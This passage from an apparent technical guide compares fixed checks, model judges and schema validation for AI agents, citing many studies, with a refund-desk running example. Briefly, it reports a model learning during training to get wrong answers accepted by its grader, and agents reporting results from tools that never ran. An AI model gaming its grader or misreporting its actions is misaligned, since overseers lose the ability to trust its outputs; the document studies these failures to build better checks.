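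Their models date from 2024 or earlier, but later work supports the argument. Iyengar proves an exact version of the formula and extends it to several producers with shared weaknesses. Iyengar also shows that q depends on the producer. The share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests miss more of a stronger model's mistakes, but a program that passes can still be more likely to be correct because the model makes fewer mistakes. A builder who changes the agent's model needs to measure both p and q again.

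More attempts don't raise the limit, so the check has to improve by lowering the ratio q/s. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the accuracy of resampling depends on the check's ROC curve, which plots the share of right work that passes (s) against the share of wrong work that passes (q) as the pass threshold changes. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers s from 1 to 0.8 and q from 0.1 to 0.05. The limit for the agent with 30% accuracy rises from 81% to 87%, but the average number of attempts needed to get a pass also rises, from 2.7 to 3.6.

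The limit applies when a system accepts any answer that passes. When a system instead picks the highest-scoring of many answers, accuracy depends on how often the top scores belong to right answers. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* uses this second method, so its results don't contradict the limit. It reports that generating more answers and having the same model verify them kept improving results, until Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1-Preview on popular benchmarks. In Iyengar's comparison, picking the answer with the highest combined score from a set of automated scorers gave 86% to 93% accuracy on competition mathematics, against about 81% with pass-or-fail judges. On graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single judge call per answer.

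### Running two checks together

A second check helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. The illustrative judge misses 40% of errors and the fixed check misses 70%. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of errors get past both, so together they catch 72%. If every error that gets past the judge also gets past the fixed check, the fixed check catches nothing new and 40% still get through. A builder can't determine which case applies from the two catch rates alone, but can find out by running both checks on a set of known errors and counting how many get past both.

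The two judges' false flags combine too. The next table uses the same illustrative rates as before, with both judges checking an agent with 0.90 accuracy.

| Arrangement | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60% | 10% | 0.903 |
| Two judges with independent errors, repair if either flags | 84% | 19% | 0.891 |
| Two judges with independent errors, repair only if both flag | 36% | 1% | 0.915 |
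| Two judges whose errors coincide | 60% | 10% | 0.903 |

Repairing whenever either judge objects catches the most errors, but it leaves the agent worse off than having no check. Requiring both judges to object catches fewer errors but gives a better result, because it almost eliminates false flags. For a weak agent, repairing on either objection works better. An agent with an accuracy of 0.50 reaches 0.68 that way, compared with 0.59 when both judges must object.

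Model judges whose errors are independent are hard to find. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. The judges accepted about half of the wrong answers on average, so if their errors had been independent, only about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more. A majority vote of nine judge calls made almost no difference on those problems, but it raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points on science questions.

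Each added check also starts from a higher accuracy than the one before it. After the fixed check, the refund agent's accuracy is 0.9225, which is above the judge's break-even point of 0.909. If the judge catches 60% of the remaining errors and its other rates stay the same, running it next lowers reliability to 0.918.

### Money and time

Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. A judge at the refund desk might read 3,000 tokens of policy, records and conversation and write a 400-token verdict. The table prices that call using late-2026 list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and the OpenAI and Google Cloud price lists. The last column shows how many calls a fixed check would have to replace to recover its cost of $400 (four hours of work at $100 an hour).

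| Judge model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per call | Calls to recover $400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.05 | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.04 | 10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $0.02 | 20,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $0.02 | 20,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.01 | 40,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0005 | 800,000 |

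A desk that handles 1,000 refunds a day would recover the $400 in 20 days if the check replaced Claude Opus 5.5, but would need more than two years if it replaced Claude Haiku 5.5. The choice of judge therefore affects the calculation more than any likely error in the labour estimate. A cheaper judge may have worse error rates, though, which the builder has to measure for the particular model.

The cost of a call also depends on how much the judge reasons, because Google Cloud bills reasoning as output. If a judge priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, the call costs 10 cents instead of two. Caching lowers the cost. Anthropic charges Opus users 20 cents per million tokens, instead of $4, to reread cached text. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are a policy that never changes, the two-cent call falls to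 about one cent. Batch processing halves the price, but it is asynchronous, so it suits overnight audits better than a refund with a customer waiting.

Fixed checks have running costs too. Comparing two dates or querying the company's own database costs practically nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens in the results. Tests need somewhere to run, and Anthropic rents out containers (isolated environments for running code) at five cents an hour with a five-minute minimum, after 1,550 free hours a month. A short test run beyond the free hours therefore costs about 0.4 cents, which is a fifth of the price of the Opus call but about eight times the price of the Haiku call. At that price, cost alone would never be a reason to replace the Haiku judge with tests in a container.

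The number of calls needed to break even is:

cost of writing the check / (cost of a judge call − cost of running the check)

With the container, the $400 check breaks even against a two-cent judge after about 25,000 calls, up from 20,000. Maintenance also sets a minimum monthly volume. If updating the check for refund policy changes takes a programmer half an hour a month, at a cost of $50, the check must replace 2,500 two-cent calls a month just to cover its upkeep. A judge needs upkeep too, because someone has to revise its prompt when the policy changes and compare its verdicts with a person's.

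Repairs also cost money. At an accuracy of 0.90, the illustrative judge flags 15% of all outputs and the fixed check flags 3%. If each repair costs 10 cents, the judge's flags add an average of 1.5 cents per refund, raising the cost of a two-cent call to 3.5 cents.

The time a judge takes depends mainly on how much it writes. At an illustrative speed of 80 tokens per second, a 400-token verdict takes five seconds, and 4,000 tokens of reasoning add another 50. Running a judge at each of ten steps would add 50 seconds without the reasoning. Anthropic sells a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, at twice the price. A date comparison or database lookup usually takes a fraction of a second, but a large test suite can take longer than a judge.

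The best arrangement can depend on whether money or time is scarcer. Iyengar priced attempts at programming problems in several ways, using a set of public tests as the check. Always using the strongest model worked best when the price per token rose slowly with model size. Response time can rise slowly in the same way when a provider runs large models on more hardware. When the price rose in proportion to model size, always using the strongest model gave a solve rate about 0.9 percentage points lower than the best mix.

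### The cost of an uncaught error

The cheapest check is not necessarily the one that saves the most money, because the errors it misses have a cost. If *L* is the average loss from a wrong output, the expected cost per output is:

cost of the check + (share flagged × cost of a repair) + (1 − p′)L

The table compares four options for the refund agent, using two values of L. As before, the agent is right 90% of the time, a judge call costs 2 cents and a repair costs 10 cents. The fixed check's $400 cost is spread over 100,000 refunds. The last row adds a better judge that costs the same, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags only 2% of correct refunds. Its fix and breakage rates match the first judge's.

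| Option | Reliability | Cost per refund if an error costs $1 | Cost per refund if an error costs $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.900 | $0.10 | $5.00 |
| First judge | 0.903 | $0.13 | $4.89 |
| Fixed check | 0.923 | $0.08 | $3.88 |
| Better judge | 0.935 | $0.10 | $3.30 |

When an error costs $1, the fixed check is the cheapest option, and the first judge costs more than the errors it prevents. When an error costs $50, the better judge saves 58 cents per refund compared with the fixed check, many times the cost of the judge call. The better judge and the fixed check have the same total cost when an error costs about $1.90.

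The calculation treats all wrong outputs as equally bad, but a customer whose correct refund the agent reversed may be angrier than one whose refund was wrong from the start. Zhang allows for this by weighting harmful changes relative to successful repairs. If making a correct refund wrong is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one uncorrected, the first judge's break-even accuracy falls from 91% to 83%.

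Builders rarely know these rates precisely, but choosing between checks takes less precision than forecasting results, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. Iyengar estimated the rates from a small labelled sample of programming problems and used them to choose among 13 arrangements of models. The success forecasts were off by an average of 3.2 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the budget, but the chosen arrangement came within 1.2 points of the best one.

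The loss L needs a separate estimate for each condition. Paying a refund twice costs the company the price of the order, while a curt reply may cost very little. A two-cent judge is therefore cheap if it catches even a few duplicate refunds. At the rates in the table, even the better judge is worth running only if an error costs more than about 86 cents.

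## What another model call catches, misses and breaks

How often a model judge catches errors, and how often it spoils work that was right, depends on which model does the checking and what that model can see. "Another model call" can mean any of four designs:

- *The same model asked again.* The model stays in the conversation where it produced its answer and gets an instruction to review it.
- *The same model in a fresh context.* A new session receives the finished output without the conversation that led to it.
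- *A different model.* The judge comes from another model family or another company.
- *A model trained to verify.* Its developers have trained it on examples of right and wrong work.

The first design requires one extra message, while the last requires labelled examples and a training run. A result for one design may not hold for the others.

### The same model asked again

Intrinsic self-correction is when a model revises its own answer without outside information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying. Studies of newer models find that the result depends on the model and the task.

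Zhang had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise every answer. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic word problems and nine of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Some of the gains were large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56% to 84% on the cause-and-effect questions.

A change in accuracy can hide a lot of damage. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,319 arithmetic problems:

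| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 186 | 44 |
| **Wrong at first** | 381 | 708 |

Accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, although the revision broke 19% of the right answers. The model gained because it had few right answers to lose. At the same rates of fixing and breaking answers, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 65%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also broke 44 answers on this test, but it started with 1,049 right and fixed 130.

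The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

One remedy is to ask for a revision only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang trained a gate to decide this from signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86%. But on cause-and-effect questions, the gate for Qwen3-Coder-30B eliminated the whole gain from revision and left accuracy at 56%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the saved records do not establish that every gate was tested on unseen examples.

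Much of the damage occurs when models fail to recognise their own correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models by having them check and redo their own reasoning over several rounds. It also tested collecting nine verdicts from the same model instead of one.

| When the model redoes an answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
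|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict objects | 68% | 67% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine verdicts objects | 95% | 31% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Most of nine object | 70% | 70% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine object | 35% | 95% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Extra verdicts from the same model made the check stricter or more lenient, but under every rule for combining them, it broke a larger share of right answers than the share of wrong answers it fixed. The overall loss became a gain when the pipeline went back to the original answer if the model flagged an error but could not find the faulty step, or if it used up its attempts without accepting a result. Without this change, 51% of the right answers in the first situation and 77% in the second ended up wrong.

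Some models err the other way and accept too many of their own wrong answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B judged its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions and then answered again. It confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught only 32% of its errors, less than half the average that Samanta and colleagues found. Accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, partly because the model rarely flagged a right answer.

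The task also makes a large difference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. SAT problems, for example, ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only takes working through the formula. The table compares these problems with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all the questions.

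| Model and task | Accuracy before | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

Across five models, self-review removed an average of 66% of the errors on SAT problems. A few lines of code could check a SAT answer exactly, so self-review worked best where a fixed check would have been easy to write. Within BBEH, the gains were also larger on subtasks that two language models had rated easier to verify.

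Another model call can also lower scores on tasks without a single right answer. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when reviewing it, and its score fell. The other four models did better after reviewing their clues. Stav and colleagues suggest treating a revision rate as high as Haiku's as a sign that the prompt or the task needs changing.

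### The same model in a fresh context

A model may miss an error in an answer because it wrote the answer itself, or because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. A fresh context can help only with the first problem.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own output with how they handle errors that appear to come from outside. Models often failed to correct an error in their own output that they could correct when it came from someone else. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models made more corrections when they were made to continue their answer with a word such as "However", which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not use it.

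Gemma 3 27B was also better at spotting wrong trivia answers that it had not written. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a model's own wrong answer is usually the one it rates most plausible, and removing the conversation does not change that.

A test of the full design gave a weaker result. Song (*Cross-Context Review*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported findings that matched a planted error.

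| Review condition | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 27% | 32% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28% | 26% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the original instructions | 22% | 27% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 23% | 21% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single same-session review could have been due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over the single review as well, but that advantage disappeared when Song averaged all the runs and excluded one whose records could not be verified. All four conditions missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Some of the findings that matched no planted error may have been real faults.

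A fresh session takes little effort to set up, so a builder can try it without much evidence that it helps. At the refund desk, the reviewer should still receive the policy and the order record, but it doesn't need the agent's account of why the refund was justified.

### A different model

Using a different model as the checker is meant to reduce *error overlap*, the extent to which the checker misses the same errors that the producer makes. A team can measure overlap directly by collecting wrong outputs from several producers, including the pipeline's own agent, and comparing the share of each producer's errors that the checker accepts. If it accepts 40% of the agent's errors but 20% of equally difficult errors by other models, the overlap is considerable.

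Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested open models as verifiers on nine sets of problems. They scored each solver-verifier pair by how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the solver's answers overall. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers, larger within a family and largest across families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

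Lu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, and that models tended to favour solutions resembling their own reasoning. They suggest that strong models also gain little from checking themselves partly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

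Builders who use several judges also need to know how far the judges' errors overlap with each other. To measure this, they run the judges on cases with known answers and mark each verdict right or wrong. For two judges A and B, the correlation between their errors is:

ρ = (share both get wrong − share A gets wrong × share B gets wrong) / √(A's error rate × A's accuracy × B's error rate × B's accuracy)

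Suppose two judges are each wrong on 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of cases and the correlation between their errors would be zero. If both are wrong on 4.8% of cases, the correlation is (0.048 − 0.0064) / (0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.57. In that case, when one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong 60% of the time.

The average correlation ρ also gives a rough idea of how many independent votes a panel of *n* judges is worth:

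effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. On this test and two similar ones, the panel beat its best single member by at most 0.2 percentage points.

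*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports even stronger overlap among recent frontier models. The judge models had to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for judges.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
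| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Across all six frontier models, judges from different companies shared about as many errors as the Gemini models did with each other. Frontier and small models shared few errors, so mixing them gave the largest number of effectively independent votes, but not the best verdicts, because the small models were wrong so often.

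These results conflict with the advice to pick a judge from another family, but the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues had open models of up to 72 billion parameters check answers to problems. Hossain and colleagues measured the overlap in errors between much stronger models comparing responses. Some of the apparent overlap may also come from the tests. If a reference answer is wrong, accurate judges will all be marked wrong on it, which inflates the overlap more when they make few real errors. Kohli's test included many items on which human annotators disagreed. Even so, using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors, and a builder has to measure the overlap on the agent's own mistakes.

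### Asking the same judge twice

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. Random sampling was off and the model version was fixed, but the outcome still changed on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

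Most of the changes came from close calls. When the judge had called a tie, the outcome changed 43% of the time on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one answer. Asking for a verdict without reasoning cut the rate of changes to 5.6%. But the judge then called ties 43.5% of the time instead of 18.5%, so its more repeatable verdicts weren't necessarily better.

Other studies report similar variation. In a pilot with 50 prompts, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each comparison and got at least one differing verdict on 20% of the comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 13.6% of repeated verdicts flipped on average, but more than 20% flipped for about a quarter of the questions. In all three studies, judges chose between two answers, so the figures may not apply to a judge that passes or fails a single refund. Mohammadi's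 pass-or-fail judge, which ran on local hardware, gave identical verdicts when rerun on identical replies, but hosted models' outputs can vary even with sampling off.

Smaller models may be less consistent judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking proofs, but up to about 25% less consistent. It attributes much of the gap to general-purpose judging prompts. With better prompting, Qwen3.5-35B performed about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

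Repeating a call can average out this kind of variation but not a steady bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer comes first. Arena-Hard, the benchmark Yorke used, addresses order bias by running every comparison in both orders. Yorke points out that a judge could pass all the usual bias tests and still change a fifth of its verdicts on a second run.

### Grading mathematical answers

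Mathematics allows a direct comparison between fixed checks and model judges, because both can match a final answer against a known one. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs that use handwritten rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs also rejected about 14% of right answers, usually because the answer was written in an unfamiliar form. A program may not recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes".

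Model graders recognised many of the correct answers that the rules had missed. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the rules first and sent only the rejected answers to a model. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

They then used the graders to train a model, rewarding it each time its answer passed. The combined check produced a better model than the rules alone, averaging 57.3% against 55.0% on six mathematics tests. Next they replaced the general-purpose grader with one they had trained to verify. The new grader was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6%. During training, that model had learned to get wrong answers accepted. Some graders can be fooled by superficial text unrelated to the answer, and training reinforces whatever earns a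 pass. Graders that returned a verdict directly were harder to fool than those that wrote out their reasoning first.

An agent that is not being trained does not learn a judge's weaknesses in this way, but resampling can still select outputs that exploit them. A judge's score on a fixed test therefore does not fully predict how well it will work in a loop.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports an experiment by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. One model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. If 90% of the answers being graded were right, more than two-thirds of the answers the model grader rejected would be right.

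Neither pattern always holds. Gupta and Joshi also describe a trained grader that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. Results from rule-based checkers vary with their settings. In one audit, four configurations accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of equivalent answers.

Rule-based checkers do worst on complicated answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) collected 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a rule-based checker disagreed about an answer, and o3 was right in 94% of them. The set contains only disagreements, so it doesn't give either method's overall error rate. But it shows that a model grader can be worth calling when the rules reject an answer in an unusual form.

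### Frontier models as judges of proofs

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, so it may understate what current judges can do. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) tested stronger models on a harder task, deciding whether a model-written proof in advanced mathematics was valid. This requires following the argument instead of comparing a final answer.

| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
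|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted more than half of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught far more invalid proofs but rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Newer models from both companies may do better. The rates were also measured on difficult proofs, and checking a refund takes much less mathematical skill. Still, they show that a strong model can accept far too much plausible but wrong work when used as a judge.

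### Requirements that nobody has written down

The best argument for a model judge is that it can catch errors no rule covers. Suppose a customer returns a kettle she bought for her father, who has since died. The agent refunds the right amount, then recommends three other kettles he might like. A program that checks amounts and dates will pass this reply. A model judge that reads the whole exchange might catch the problem, even if the company never wrote a rule about bereavement.

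A judge can also catch mechanical failures that nobody expected. For example, Afoud and Wu's judge caught a row of dots in place of an answer. A judge is ready to use once someone writes a prompt, and a single prompt can cover intent, tone and relevance. But a judge can still miss faults in the replies it reads, and Mohammadi's small judge missed most of the invented promises.

Two studies give some idea of how accurately model judges score open-ended answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria in ordinary language. In one, which Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and 6.8% of met criteria as unmet for medical answers. For science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. A panel of frontier models supplied the reference verdicts, so these rates miss any errors the judge shared with the panel. In the other study, 18 judges were 56% to 85% accurate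 on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, with met and unmet criteria given equal weight.

A rubric is a partial specification, and a better judge cannot make up for what the rubric leaves out. Researchers in the medical and science study also trained a model against a strong judge. The judge did not become more prone to crediting unmet criteria as training went on, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts.

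Model verifiers are improving, with and without special training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has a general-purpose model compare an agent's attempts at a task in pairs, repeating each evaluation eight times and scoring three criteria separately. Submitting the top-scoring attempt beat making a single attempt on all four benchmarks, which cover coding, robotics and medical tasks. The method chooses among attempts, so a builder still needs another check to decide whether the best one is good enough to accept.

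*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained a model only to predict what a program would output, then used those predictions to pick the best of several programs written by other models. The results were only slightly worse than those from running the tests. Small models did better when separate models wrote and checked the code than when one model did both. Running the tests is still more accurate when that's possible, but a trained verifier could help when the code needs a system that isn't available.

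## Checking tool calls and structured output before they take effect

A wrong tool call can move money or overwrite a file as soon as it runs, whereas a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it. The code that executes the model's calls can reject one at any point before the tool starts, and usually the only consequence is that the model has to try again.

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, handles tool calls in a typical sequence. The code looks up the tool by name in a registry, fetches its schema, and checks the arguments for required fields, types and limits. If the arguments are invalid, the code returns an error to the agent. Otherwise, it runs the tool in an isolated environment with a time limit and returns the result.

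### One call, layer by layer

Suppose the agent at the refund desk writes this call:

```json
{
  "tool": "refund_order",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "A20417",
    "items": [
      {"name": "kettle", "cents": 3900},
      {"name": "filter", "cents": 600}
    ],
    "total_cents": 4500
  }
}
```

Each layer of checking rejects a different kind of fault.

| Layer | A version of the call that it rejects |
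|---|---|
| Parsing | The closing brace is missing |
| Tool name | The tool is "refund_purchase", which does not exist |
| Schema: required fields | There is no order_id |
| Schema: types | total_cents is the word "lots" |
| Schema: ranges | total_cents is −4500 |
| Schema: no extra fields | The agent has added "approved": true |
| Cross-field rule | total_cents is 5400, but the items add up to 4500 |
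| Permission list | The agent has permission to read orders but not to refund them |

By default, Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, ignores extra fields and converts some values to the expected type. Fuzzing, which feeds a validator generated inputs, can expose even more permissive behavior. Rules that compare one field with another need separate code. Verma (2026) notes in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* that JSON Schema, the usual language for describing JSON data, has no equivalent of validators for such rules.

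Parsing can also go wrong when the JSON is valid. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied agents whose surrounding code checked for a final answer before a tool call. When a model wrote both in one reply, the code accepted the answer and never ran the tool. Largely for this reason, in up to 42.5% of a model's runs, the agent reported results from tools that had not run.

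The refund call above passes every layer but may still be wrong. If the customer's order is A20471 and the agent swapped two digits, A20417 could be a real order that belongs to somebody else. Only a lookup in the order system can reveal that.

Gurram measured how valid but wrong arguments affect an agent's final results. After an agent wrote its first tool call, the test code replaced one argument with a wrong value that the schema allowed, such as a different city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of three model judges put the rise at only 2.5 percentage points on the same pairs, because the judges compared each answer with a description of the task and had no correct values to check against. The agents were mostly older models and often failed even without the change, but the result shows that a later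 review can easily miss a bad argument.

### Validating afterwards or constraining the decoder

A builder can enforce a schema after or during generation. *Validation after generation* checks the finished text and asks the model for another attempt if the check fails. *Constrained decoding* prevents malformed output as the model writes.

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. A constrained decoder sets the probability of each token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. After the key "total_cents", for example, the schema allows only a number. If the model gives 70% to the digit 4, 10% to other digits and 20% to a quotation mark, the decoder removes the quotation mark and the probability of 4 rises to 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5%.

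Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, extend this to a whole answer. If Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along the correct answer, then:

P(correct answer, constrained) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₜ)

No Z exceeds 1, so the constraint can't make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. In tests on eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding under those conditions. The most consistent gains came from schemas that included some knowledge of the answer, for example that it had exactly four letters.

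Constrained decoding adds some delay. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compared two tools for it. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines averaged 2 to 5 seconds per schema, depending on the model, and slowed four of the five models by 9% to 13%.

Validating output after the model generates it works with any model and any rule that code can express, but it can take many retries. Verma put schemas in the prompts of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and validated the replies with Pydantic. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed. On a three-step task, which needs at least three attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

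The most common failure was JSON wrapped in Markdown code fences. Removing the fences made only 48% of the 681 wrapped replies valid. Most of the others had a text field over its length limit, which the original error message did not mention because parsing had stopped at the first fence. A validator should therefore remove the fences, check again and log both faults.

Strict validation can also reject a call when the model intended the right action. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) merged several tools into one and found that models often kept calling the original names. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, executing those calls as the actions the model plainly intended raised the success rate by 69 percentage points over rejecting them. In other setups, rejecting the call and letting the model retry worked better by up to 13 percentage points. A team that renames a tool could accept the old name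 for a while if it maps to exactly one action.

### Valid output with wrong values

With constrained decoding, all five of Chavan's small models reached 100% schema validity. Without it, one was already at 100% and the other four were between 78.6% and 92.9%. Some errors disappeared, such as prices written as text instead of numbers, but others remained. One task required a web search and then an email. The smallest model wrote only the search, and this output was valid because the schema required only that there be at least one call. Another model wrote both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

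A schema may add nothing when a model already writes valid calls. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema changed the accuracy of Llama and Mistral models on a function-calling benchmark by 0.0 percentage points.

Stronger models show the same gap between validity and accuracy. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data into JSON from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 produced schema-valid JSON 99% of the time, but only 80% of its values matched the reference and 47% of its records were fully correct. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". The researchers work for a company whose own model was in the test.

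Models can also fail to produce valid output when a schema is very large. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a schema with 369 fields for company financial reports. None returned a valid result. Splitting such a schema into smaller ones is an obvious remedy, though code then has to check that the parts agree.

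### Does a required format make answers worse?

Much of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format, before any decoder enforces it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions. For the six open models, asking for a format such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call recovered most of the loss, but used about twice as many tokens.

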